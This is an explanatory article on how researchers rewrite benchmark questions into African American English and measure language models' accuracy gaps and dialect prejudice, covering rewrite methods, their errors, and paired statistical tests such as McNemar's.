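# Testing language models with African American English: performance gaps on reading and reasoning tasks

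## What is African American English, and why rewrite test questions into it?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation differ in regular ways from those of Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well a model understands English. Almost all benchmarks are in SAE. Since 2022, several research groups have rewritten benchmark questions into AAE, kept the correct answers, and compared a model's accuracy on the two versions.

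### The grammar of AAE

In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised the variety that many of its Black students spoke and decided to take it into account when teaching Standard American English (SAE). A public dispute followed. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English" as incorrect and demeaning.

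The table shows seven features of AAE grammar, with examples from three sources. The *Survey chapter* on AAE is part of APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* is a University of Oregon page with recordings of speakers. *VALUE* (2022), by Ziems, Chen and colleagues, is an AAE version of a well-known benchmark.

| Feature | AAE example | SAE meaning |
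|---|---|---|
| Dropped "is" or "are" | He nice. | He is nice. |
| Habitual "be" | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. |
| Completive "done" | Bruce done left. | Bruce has already left. |
| Stressed "been" (linguists write BIN) | Sue BIN singing. | Sue started singing a long time ago and is still singing. |
| Negative concord (one negation, marked on several words) | He don't have no camera. | He doesn't have a camera. |
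| Uninflected verb | She study linguistics. | She studies linguistics. |
| Bare possessive | Sue book | Sue's book |

The limits on these features are the clearest sign that AAE has a grammar. Speakers leave out "is" and "are" but never "am", so "He nice" is AAE and "I coming over" is not. Habitual "be" can only describe something that recurs. According to APiCS, a speaker can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" about churches in general but not about one particular pool, because a pool's location is permanent. "Sue singing" describes what Sue is doing now, while "Sue be singing" describes a habit. SAE needs an adverb such as "usually" to make that distinction.

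Some of the features also occur in other dialects. ORAAL notes that negative concord ("don't have no") is found in vernacular dialects of English generally, so a model that has trouble with it would presumably have trouble with many white working-class speakers too. Using "ain't" in place of "didn't" ("I ain't know what Freaknik was") seems to be specific to AAE.

People also vary in their use of these features. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes a continuum in which not every speaker uses every feature, not all African Americans speak AAE, and some speakers are not African American. This makes speakers hard to count. Papers on language models often give a figure of about 33 million, or 80% of African Americans, which goes back to a 1997 book by the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green.

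The variety has several names. Many computing papers use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and "Ebonics" became widely known through the Oakland dispute. ORAAL prefers African American Language, following the linguists Sonja Lanehart and Ayesha Malik, who consider it more neutral about the variety's contested ties to English and to Africa. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, by Deas, Grieser and colleagues, also uses that name, and calls SAE "White Mainstream English" to avoid implying that the speech of Black Americans is non-standard. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon, whom ORAAL quotes, keep "African American English", partly because most speakers see themselves primarily as speakers of English.

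### Earlier failures of language technology

Software had trouble with AAE long before chatbots became common. Ziems and colleagues list studies from 2016 onwards in which programs struggled to identify the language of AAE text, label its words as nouns or verbs, and work out the grammatical structure of its sentences. Other studies they list found severe racial disparities in the speech recognition of virtual assistants and in the hate-speech detectors of online platforms. The detectors go wrong partly because of vocabulary. In AAE "his ass" can work as a kind of pronoun, so "I divorced his ass" means "I divorced him", but a filter may flag it as obscene. Deas and colleagues collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, lyrics, interviews and other sources, and AAE speakers rewrote each one in SAE with the same meaning and, as nearly as possible, the same tone. A standard list of offensive words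 matched an average of 0.33 words per text in the originals and 0.25 in the SAE versions. A filter that counts such words would, on average, rate the AAE texts as more toxic than SAE versions with the same meaning.

Each of these studies dealt with one kind of program. Ziems and colleagues believed that nobody had yet examined AAE systematically across a broad set of language-understanding tasks, so they rewrote seven tasks from GLUE, the best-known collection, into AAE.

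### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing sets of English questions about single sentences or pairs of sentences, and averaged a model's results into one score. By July 2019, the best model score, 88.4, had passed the estimate for people, 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore assembled eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could still solve. People stayed ahead on these for about a year and a half, until the DeBERTa model scored 89.9 in December 2020, against 89.8 for people, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). A dialect comparison can still use benchmarks that models do well on, because it needs questions that a model can answer in SAE, which leaves room for errors to appear in AAE.

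*AAVENUE* (Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues, 2024) rewrites five tasks, four from SuperGLUE and one from GLUE. In BoolQ (Boolean Questions), the model reads a short Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question that someone typed into Google. In MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension), the model reads a paragraph and a question, then marks each candidate answer as true or false. Several answers may be true, and the needed facts are spread over more than one sentence. In COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, given "My body cast a shadow over the grass", it chooses between "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut" as the cause.

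WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one item, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in a book, and the text continues, "He should have been more truthful." The model must decide whether "he" is Pete, which grammar alone does not settle. SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is the task from GLUE, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

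An invented item in the style of BoolQ looks like this in the two varieties:

| | SAE version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Marcus works nights at the bakery. He doesn't have a car, so his sister usually drives him home. | Marcus work nights at the bakery. He don't have no car, so his sister be driving him home. |
| Question | Does Marcus drive himself home? | Do Marcus drive hisself home? |
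| Correct answer | No | No |

The AAE passage has an uninflected verb ("work"), negative concord ("don't have no car") and habitual "be", which here means "usually". A model that cancelled out the two negatives would take the passage to mean that Marcus has a car, and might answer "yes".

### The logic of the matched pair

The two versions of the Marcus question are a matched pair, which is one test question written in both SAE and AAE, with the same correct answer. A researcher gives both versions to the same model with the same instructions and marks the answers in the same way. The dialect gap is the model's accuracy on the SAE versions minus its accuracy on the AAE versions, in percentage points. A model that gets 90% right in SAE and 84% right in AAE has a dialect gap of 6 points. If the rewrite preserves the meaning and the correct answer, any difference in accuracy beyond chance must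 come from how the model handles the wording.

Researchers could instead test models on text that AAE speakers wrote for their own purposes. Such text rarely comes with questions and known answers, and it differs from a Wikipedia passage in much more than dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that dialect correlates strongly with topic, so comparing unrelated AAE and SAE texts mixes the effects of the two. Using AAE and SAE versions with the same meaning gives more control but is somewhat less realistic.

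Blaming the model for a gap in scores assumes that both versions of a question have the same meaning and are equally difficult. Even a small change in wording can alter the meaning. For example, a rewriter might turn "His sister usually drives him home" into "His sister driving him home". The new sentence is good AAE, but it describes one trip now in progress. A question about what usually happens can then no longer be answered with certainty, so a model that changes its answer hasn't made a mistake.

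*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tried to measure how much such drift matters. The study had a language model translate 17,479 tweets from AAE into SAE and back, and asked six other models to label the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of them, Gemma-3, gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label in 84.9% of cases. Agreement was 86.6% among the cases in which Gemma-3's label stayed the same after translation back into AAE and AAE speakers found the returned text natural. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the second figure. For that model, at least, faulty translation does not seem to explain most of the disagreement. The tweets have no correct labels to check against, though, and a translation can lose details that a reading question would depend on without changing the sentiment label.

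The two versions of a question must also be equally difficult, and sentences with the same meaning can still take different amounts of work to understand. In speech, the stress on BIN in "Sue BIN singing" makes clear that Sue began singing long ago. Ordinary spelling does not show stress, so readers of "Sue been singing" have to infer it from the context. If a question depends on when she began, the AAE version may be harder even for people who speak AAE. Researchers can check this directly by giving both versions to people who know both varieties and comparing their scores.

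### Brittleness, unequal service and prejudice

Researchers cite dialect gaps as evidence that a model is brittle, that it serves some users worse than others, or that it is prejudiced against AAE speakers. These are different conclusions, and each needs evidence beyond the gap itself.

A model is brittle if its answers change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Brittleness is a claim only about the model, and it is the claim closest to what a matched pair measures. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), for which AAE speakers were hired to rewrite 1,216 reasoning questions, treats dialect as one of many ways to rephrase a problem without altering it. To show that AAE in particular lowers accuracy, a researcher also needs a set of SAE paraphrases for comparison. If accuracy falls just as far on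 those, the model is brittle in general and AAE has no special effect. A model can also be brittle without an accuracy gap. If it gets 50 questions wrong in AAE that it got right in SAE, and 50 others right that it got wrong, 100 answers have changed but its accuracy is the same.

The claim of unequal service is that people who write to a model in AAE get worse help than people who write in SAE. Lin and colleagues also make this claim, and argue that a gap pushes AAE speakers to switch to SAE to get the full benefit of the technology. The cause of the errors matters less for this claim, because if users actually write the way the test questions are written, and the model fails them more often, the service is unequal whatever the reason.

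A claim that chatbots serve AAE speakers less well needs evidence about how those speakers write to chatbots, what they ask for, and how wrong answers affect them, but there is little such evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) observe that most evaluations have relied on synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text. They used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations instead. Research on speech recognition has gone further by studying users. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that recognition errors harmed African American users psychologically and made them feel like outsiders. Comparable work on chatbots would support a claim of unequal service far better than another accuracy table. Dialect and race also do not coincide,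 so a gap in accuracy between AAE and SAE questions does not measure how well a model serves Black users as a group.

A model's accuracy on reading questions doesn't directly measure whether it is prejudiced against the speaker. A model can misread "don't have no car" without associating anything bad with the person who wrote it. Hofmann and colleagues tested for prejudice with a method called matched guise probing. They put a text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities a model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" after an AAE text and after an SAE text. The texts included 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, and the models were 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newest from 2023. The prompts didn't mention race, but the models associated AAE with strongly negative traits. In invented trials where the defendant's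 words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when those words were in AAE and 62.1% when they were in SAE.

To check whether a general bias against non-standard text could explain the pattern, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with noisy text, and found that neither could account for the stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) also found stereotypes about African Americans in what three models wrote when prompted to produce AAE.

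Models that are better at processing AAE can also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Among the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, the larger ones had lower perplexity on AAE text, meaning they predicted it better, but showed stronger covert stereotypes about the people who wrote it. A developer could therefore close the dialect gap on every benchmark without reducing the prejudice.

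## How is a test question rewritten into African American English?

Researchers rewrite test questions into African American English (AAE) by using a program that applies grammatical rules, using a language model, or paying AAE speakers to do it. The new version must be recognisable to AAE speakers as AAE, and it must mean the same as the original so that the correct answer stays correct. Most projects have checked the first requirement more thoroughly than the second.

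The table shows how each method might rewrite one sentence from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. In the full problem, John has $50, the trip costs $300 and his school will pay half, so he still needs $100.

| Method | Version | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| None (SAE) | John is raising money for a school trip. | GSM8K |
| Rules and word list | John raising paper fa a school trip. | Invented illustration |
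| Language model, shown three AAE sentences | John raisin' money fo' a school trip. | Invented illustration |
| Language model, given written instructions | John raising money for a school trip. | Invented illustration |
| AAE speaker | John been raisin' money fo' a school trip. | ReDial, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues |

### Rewriting by rule

Ziems and colleagues produced VALUE, their AAE version of GLUE, with a program that changes a sentence's grammar first and its vocabulary second. The order matters because the program relies on a parser, software that labels each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and works out how the words depend on each other. Parsers work best on SAE, so the program parses the original sentence before changing anything. In "John is raising money", the parser should label "is" as an auxiliary verb that belongs to "raising", and "money" as the object.

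The program has rules for 11 features of AAE, drawn from linguists' descriptions, and each rule applies only under certain conditions. The program drops most auxiliaries, which turns "John is raising" into "John raising". Where "is" or "are" is the main verb, it drops the word only if SAE would allow a contraction. "He is nice" can become "He's nice" in SAE, so "He nice" is possible in AAE. SAE doesn't allow "I know where he's", so "is" has to stay in "I know where he is".

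For negative concord, the program looks for a negated verb with an indefinite object and makes the object negative too. In "He doesn't have a camera", "a camera" becomes "no camera". The rule doesn't change proper names, pronouns, or definite objects such as "the camera". Other rules involve chance. When the program finds "have" before a past participle, it replaces "have" with "done" or "been", each half the time. These two words differ in meaning, so the program sometimes picks a meaning at random.

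#### Learning a word list from tweets

Ziems and colleagues knew of no comprehensive AAE dictionary, so they built a word list from TwitterAAE, a public collection of tweets. They trained a word-embedding model on the tweets. The model gives each word a position, described by 200 numbers, and places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. "With" and "wit" are close because people use them in the same kinds of sentence, but their positions differ slightly because "wit" tends to appear alongside other AAE spellings.

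The researchers used that small difference to find more pairs. They began with ten known pairs, including the/tha, with/wit and something/somethin. For each pair they subtracted one word's position from the other's, and then they averaged the ten results:

c = average of (x − y) over the ten pairs

The result, c, is a direction in the space that separates SAE forms from AAE forms. They then scored other pairs of words, w and v, by how closely the difference between them pointed the same way:

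score = cos(c, w − v)

A score near 1 means that the two words differ in the same way as "the" and "tha". To keep out unrelated words, the researchers considered only pairs about as close together as the known pairs. This left 2,460 pairs. They then removed mismatches such as fishin/kayakin and mom/gramps by hand, leaving 1,988.

The method predictably produces mismatches like these, because words that occur in similar contexts need not be synonyms. People write about mothers and grandfathers in much the same way. Some doubtful pairs also passed the check. One of the list's replacements for "probably" is "def", which usually means "definitely", so the change could alter the answer to a question about what a text implies. The list also pairs "money" with "paper", which is a real slang use, but a model might reasonably interpret "paper" as stationery when a mathematics problem includes "John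 raising paper". Where the list offers several replacements for a word, the program picks one at random.

#### What speakers in Atlanta accepted

To check the grammatical rules, the researchers worked with AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community through DataWorks, a data-annotation initiative at Georgia Tech. Four of the speakers helped design the questions. They disliked the word "acceptability" because it recalled a long history of people calling their speech improper, so the final question was "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?"

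Three speakers then judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. The share of changes that at least two speakers accepted ranged from 91.4%, for "it" or "dey" in place of "there" (as in "It's some milk in the fridge"), to 97.9%, for possessives without 's, such as "Rolanda bed". All three speakers accepted 57.9% of the changes for the first feature and 85.3% for the second.

Agreement between the speakers was weak. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.26. A majority can still accept most rewrites when agreement is weak. If three people each rejected one rewrite in ten at random, a majority would accept about 97% of the rewrites, and all three would accept 73%. The figures for negative concord were similar, at 95.9% and 73.6%. Individual speakers therefore accepted roughly nine in ten of these changes but had little agreement about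 which ones were wrong, and a majority vote hides most of that disagreement.

In early discussions, the speakers differed less about grammar than about what people could comfortably say in a given setting, so the researchers added a separate ten-point scale from "not very cool" to "cool". GLUE's source texts also include journalism, and some speakers marked AAE as an error simply because they had never seen it in a newspaper.

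The speakers in the validation saw only grammatical changes, although word swaps were the most common change in most tasks. In MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, the program swapped words in 69% of items and used negative concord in 4%. The question about making sense also concerned grammar, so a rewrite could pass even if its meaning had changed.

#### The gold test set

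Ziems and colleagues also built a smaller "gold" test set so that they would not rely on the program alone. Speakers read the program's sentences and either confirmed that they were natural or wrote their own translations. They confirmed 11,895 and rewrote 5,307, including almost half of those in QQP, a set of paired questions. About 69% of the gold set is therefore still the program's wording, and speakers might have written something else if they had started from the SAE sentence.

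The speakers' comments and the published examples show that several errors come from applying a rule too widely. The program dropped "is" from a definition, which left "Hyperthymesia, or hyperthymesic syndrome, a disorder". It turned "has not been solved" into "done not been solved". In one published example, "I don't really care for snow peas" became "i don't really care fa snow no peas", because the program put "no" in the middle of a compound noun. VALUE also has no rule for habitual "be", one of the best-known features of AAE, although speakers pointed out places where it belonged.

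VALUE adds AAE features wherever its rules allow, so its sentences contain more of them than most speakers would use. Its 2023 successor, Multi-VALUE, covers many English dialects and applies each rule with a set probability. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which uses Multi-VALUE on exam-style questions, cautions that the resulting mix of features may still differ from a real speaker's.

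### Rewriting by language model

In 2022 Ziems and colleagues also tried a neural network called STRAP, which learned to imitate the style of AAE tweets. Its sentences were more varied than the program's, but it often lost the meaning. It turned a sentence saying that the real market for filters is Dilbert's boss and not Mom and Dad into "Dilbert not a momma or a dad lmao". Two years later, language models could follow instructions much better, and researchers began using them to do the whole rewrite.

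#### AAVENUE: three examples

For *AAVENUE*, Gupta and colleagues sampled 1,000 items from each of five tasks and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate them into AAE. The prompt included three example AAE sentences from VALUE. One was "Cochran pontificated windily for da camera", which differs from the original only in the spelling of "the". Another contained the phrase "asking his ass to explain". Ziems and colleagues had excluded that construction from their validation because the speakers in Atlanta found it sensitive.

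So few examples don't show how much the model should change, and these ones encourage respelling. A model that copied them might turn John's sentence into "John raisin' money fo' a school trip". It could also add features that none of the examples contain, since its training data includes plenty of AAE and imitations of AAE.

Ten AAE speakers from the Bronx and Queens rated how accurately the translations reflected AAE, from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 7.02 for BoolQ to 7.27 for MultiRC. These scores are decent but hard to interpret without ratings of VALUE or of text by AAE speakers on the same scale. They also don't measure whether the translations preserved meaning, because a translation that reversed a sentence's meaning could still be convincing AAE.

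Gupta and colleagues compared their AAVENUE translations with VALUE's by having five language models choose between them. GPT-4-turbo chose the AAVENUE version of BoolQ passages 94.5% of the time, but Gemini-1.5-Pro chose VALUE's version of the BoolQ questions more often, by 53.4% to 44.2%. These choices are weak evidence about the quality of the AAE, because the benchmark is meant to test how well such models handle AAE.

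#### Zhou and colleagues: written instructions

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, objected that AAVENUE relied on three arbitrary examples and favoured phonetic spellings such as "dat". They wanted written AAE, so they replaced the examples with instructions. Their prompt lists 11 features, each with a short explanation, an SAE sentence and its AAE counterpart. No instruction covers respelling. A model that followed them strictly would turn John's sentence into "John raising money for a school trip".

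The prompt's example of habitual "be" is mistaken. It turns "he is in his house", which normally describes the present moment, into "he be in his house", which describes a habit. A model that followed this example could turn other statements about a single moment into statements about habits.

Zhou and colleagues tested their converter against AAVENUE's on 100 sentences. Twelve AAE speakers compared the two versions and preferred the new one in 74% to 79% of cases, depending on whether they were judging fluency, coherence, understandability or overall quality. When three other speakers rated realism out of 10, the difference was much smaller, at 7.97 against 7.62. GPT-4 had written the 100 test sentences, and a published sample is about the benefits of exercise and a balanced diet. These sentences were easier to translate than the converter's real material, which consisted of 2,850 questions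 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 1,333 logic questions from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard.

Zhou and colleagues used round-trip translation to check whether the exam questions had kept their meaning. GPT-4 Turbo translated 100 of the AAE questions back into SAE, and two people and GPT-4 Turbo itself compared the results with the originals. On average, they found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of cases. In one failure, the original question asked which statement about remote procedure calls is true. The AAE version asked which one "hold weight", and the return translation asked which one is "significant". In one answer option, "cannot call procedures" had become "can't holler at procedures". Neither phrase comes from the 11 instructions, so the model had added the slang itself.

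Translating a question back into SAE can hide errors in the AAE version, and it can also add new ones. A model may guess what a garbled question originally meant and restore that meaning. In the example above, "hold weight" is at least close to "is true", and part of the shift happened in the translation back. The 93.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the AAE questions kept their meaning. If it is about right, some 180 of the 2,850 MMLU questions changed meaning.

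#### EnDive: removing similar rewrites

Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) extended the AAVENUE approach to 12 tasks and five dialects in *EnDive*, using GPT-4o to translate. They say their examples come from eWAVE, a database of English dialect grammar, but the AAE prompt in their appendix contains the same three VALUE sentences as AAVENUE's. They also made Multi-VALUE versions for comparison. The rule program turned one premise in a logic task into "All social mediums applications containing chat features are softwares", while GPT-4o produced the far more natural "All social media apps with chat features, they software".

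Speakers of each dialect rated a sample of 120 translations on a scale of 1 to 7. The AAE translations averaged 6.28 each for faithfulness to the original meaning, fluency, and formality. Asking speakers directly about meaning improved on AAVENUE.

The *EnDive* team then used a score called BLEU to remove every translation that was too similar to its original. Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation. It measures how many single words and runs of two, three and four words in one text also occur in another. A score of 1 means the texts are identical.

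The invented rewrite "John raising money for a school trip" shows how the score works. All seven of its words occur in the SAE sentence, as do five of its six two-word runs, four of its five three-word runs and three of its four four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

(7/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = 0.84

It then applies a penalty of 0.87, because the rewrite is one word shorter than the original, and the result is 0.73. *EnDive* discarded translations that scored 0.7 or more, so it would have discarded this sentence if it were scored alone, even though dropping "is" is a central feature of AAE grammar. "John raisin' money fo' a school trip" has the same grammar but would have been kept, because the two respelled words break up nearly all the runs of matching words. A real GSM8K problem has several sentences, and its score depends on the changes in all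 of them, but the filter is still more likely to keep a translation with respelled words than one with only small grammatical changes.

The share of AAE items that the filter removed varied widely:

| Task | Removed |
|---|---|
| LogicBench, multiple choice (logic) | 0% |
| MultiRC (reading) | 1.4% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 16.4% |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 31.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 84.2% |

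HumanEval lost the most, with only 26 of its 164 problems remaining in AAE. This is probably because much of each question is program code, which a translator has to leave unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues reported BLEU scores for AAVENUE but did not use them as a filter. The scores show that the same model, given the same three examples, changed MultiRC far more than BoolQ. In MultiRC, 95% of the translated paragraphs scored below 0.3, which means that little of the original wording survived. In BoolQ, only 19% of the passages scored that low.

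#### Exaggeration in model-written AAE

Language models tend to overdo AAE. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans judged whether continuations of recorded AAE conversations contained AAE features. They gave GPT's continuations an average of 1.18 and the speakers' real words 0.18, on a scale where negative numbers meant disagreement. This makes the high ratings for AAVENUE and similar benchmarks harder to trust, since asking how well a text reflects AAE may reward exaggeration. Dunlap and McCoy found that AAE composed by models was more positive in tone than AAE written by people. If this also happens when models translate text into AAE, the answers to questions about sentiment could become less clear.

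Stricter instructions and full checking may improve the rewrites. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 nano, and told it to translate literally without adding, removing or rephrasing anything. One native speaker then checked every translation for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped content. This covers both requirements for a good rewrite, but relies on one person's judgement.

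AAVENUE, *EnDive* and the converter by Zhou and colleagues all rely on VALUE for either their examples or their list of features, so their agreement with VALUE or with each other is not fully independent confirmation.

### Rewriting by AAE speakers

Lin and colleagues used human writers rather than a converter for ReDial. Through a data company, they hired 13 people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks. People with a background in computer science rewrote the coding questions. Of the 11 who gave personal details, all were between 23 and 35 and had university degrees, and nine were men. ReDial therefore reflects how a fairly narrow group writes AAE.

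The researchers asked the writers to make each question natural in their dialect without changing its intention. The writers had to keep numbers, units, equations, names and program code unchanged, but they could add fillers or drop nonessential words. The researchers forbade AI tools and disabled copying and pasting. The answer box already contained the original text, so editing it was easier than retyping it into a chatbot.

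Each question then went through several checks:

1. A second AAE speaker edited anything that sounded unnatural.
2. People who did not speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there.
3. GPT-4o judged three times whether the new version was a valid paraphrase. If it said no all three times, a person looked at the question again.
4. Faulty questions went back to the AAE speakers for correction, until everything passed.

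This is the most careful procedure described here, and it covers both requirements. Its weak point is the second step, because someone who doesn't speak AAE can confirm that "$50" is still in the question but may miss a subtle change in meaning.

The speaker who rewrote John's problem changed more than the grammar. "John is raising money" became "John been raisin' money", which suggests that he started some time ago. In the next sentence, "has applied for help" became "done ask the school fo' help". The rewritten final question begins "How much money John be missing", with a "be" that VALUE's rules could not have produced. The answer is still $100. In the instructions around the problem, the speaker changed "encode the final answer" to "wrap it up". A rule-based program would not make that change, because it concerns how people phrase a request rather than grammar.

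That freedom can also change a question. In one ReDial logic problem, the premise that all bears in zoos "are not wild" became "ain't considered wild" in the AAE version. These are logically different, because a bear could be wild without being considered wild. In a coding problem, the speaker explained why the first example returns "False", which the SAE version does not do. Both rewrites passed every check. Only one speaker rewrote each question, so such choices also depend on who received it.

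### Choosing a method

Methods vary largely because of cost. *DialectLLM* (2026) says that hiring native speakers works well but is too expensive on a large scale, and that rule programs tend to exaggerate. It combines the two automatic methods by having a language model apply changes that linguists who speak the dialect have approved. Other projects start from real AAE text, such as the tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*.

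The main reason to keep using rules is that a researcher can introduce one feature alone, such as negative concord, and see whether a model's accuracy falls. This is impossible when a speaker or a language model rewrites the question and changes many features at once.

| | Rule-based | Model-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expert time to write the rules, then almost nothing per question | A small charge per question, plus any checking by speakers | Wages for writers and checkers |
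| Scale so far | 390,690 items in VALUE's largest task | 8,377 questions per dialect in *EnDive*, before filtering | 1,216 questions in ReDial |
| Control over single features | High: each rule can run alone | Low: models add changes that nobody requested | Low: speakers choose their own features |
| Typical errors | Rules applied in the wrong place ("snow no peas"), false synonyms, too many features | Unrequested slang ("holler at procedures"), phonetic spelling, stereotyped language | Small changes in meaning ("ain't considered wild"), added explanations, personal habits |

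## How is a performance gap measured and separated from chance?

The dialect gap is the difference between a model's scores on the AAE and SAE versions of the same questions. It is easy to calculate once the answers are marked, but harder to attribute to dialect. Even a model that handles AAE and SAE equally well will usually score slightly differently on the two versions, because on some questions it is almost equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer.

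Researchers must choose how to score the answers. Zhou and colleagues let each model write an explanation, then used a language model to pick out the letter of the final answer. Its choices agreed almost perfectly with a person's reading of 100 outputs. Lin and colleagues told models to put most answers between two markers. AAE speakers had rewritten that instruction too, so a model could conceivably lose points for formatting errors as well as reasoning errors.

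### Absolute and relative gaps

Papers report gaps in two ways:

absolute gap = SAE accuracy − AAE accuracy

relative gap = (SAE accuracy − AAE accuracy) / SAE accuracy

The absolute gap is the dialect gap in percentage points. The relative gap is the dialect gap as a percentage of the model's SAE accuracy. The table also shows the relative increase in errors. Its first three rows come from AAVENUE and the last from ReDial. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

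| Model and task | SAE | AAE | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, COPA | 97.6% | 96.8% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | 88.3% | 85.3% | 3.0 | 3.4% | 26% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, WSC | 48.8% | 48.5% | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Average of 13 models, integrated reasoning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 | 30% | 13% |

When accuracy is near 100%, the absolute and relative gaps are almost the same, and both can look small even when the number of errors rises sharply, as it does for GPT-4-turbo on COPA. When accuracy is low, the relative gap is much larger than the absolute one. On the integrated tasks, the models lost 9 points, a relative drop of 30% that a reader could mistake for a loss of 30 points.

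Guessing also makes low scores harder to interpret. On a four-option exam, a model that guesses gets about 25%. Suppose a weak model scores 30% in SAE and 27% in AAE. Its absolute gap is 3 points and its relative gap is 10%, but its lead over guessing has shrunk from 5 points to 2, a loss of 60%. WSC is a yes/no task, so guessing gives about 50%. Gemini-1.5-Flash was already at that level in SAE and its score had little room to fall, so its tiny gap does not show that it handles AAE well.

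A gap given as a percentage may be relative or absolute. Zhou and colleagues report an average drop of 15.5% on social science questions, which is a relative gap. The absolute gap in the same results averages 11.0 points.

### McNemar's test

Two accuracy figures are not enough to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. A researcher also needs to know how often the model was right in one version and wrong in the other. These are the counts for GPT-4o-mini on AAVENUE's BoolQ questions:

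| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in SAE | 837 | 45 | 882 |
| Wrong in SAE | 15 | 102 | 117 |
| Total | 852 | 147 | 999 |

The gap comes entirely from the 60 questions, called discordant pairs, that the model got right in only one of the two versions. It got 45 of them wrong only in AAE and 15 right only in AAE, for a net loss of 30 out of 999, or 3.0 percentage points. The 837 questions it got right in both versions and the 102 it got wrong in both don't affect the gap.

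If the model were equally accurate in both varieties, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour AAE as SAE. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. With b for the pairs that are right only in SAE and c for those right only in AAE, the formula is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

A statistic of 15 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001, which is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the model were equally accurate on both versions. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which here requires a statistic above 3.84. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the BoolQ gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 4.5 points.

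Using the pairs makes a large difference. If the two scores were treated as results on two unrelated sets of 999 questions, the p-value would be just under 0.05. Questions vary a lot in difficulty, and an unpaired comparison has to allow for the possibility that one set was harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example comparing two models on HumanEval's 164 coding problems. At around 50% accuracy, a difference has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, but about 8 in a paired test.

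#### Small numbers of discordant pairs

On AAVENUE's 500 COPA questions, GPT-4-turbo made 12 errors in SAE and 16 in AAE. It missed 8 questions in both dialects, 4 only in SAE, and 8 only in AAE.

With so few discordant pairs, a researcher can calculate the probability directly instead of using the χ² approximation. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, and 794 of them have four heads or fewer. An equally lopsided result in the other direction also counts, so the probability that a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven (the p-value) is 2 × 794 / 4,096, or about 0.39.

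This exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. For COPA, the mid-p value is about 0.27, still far from significant.

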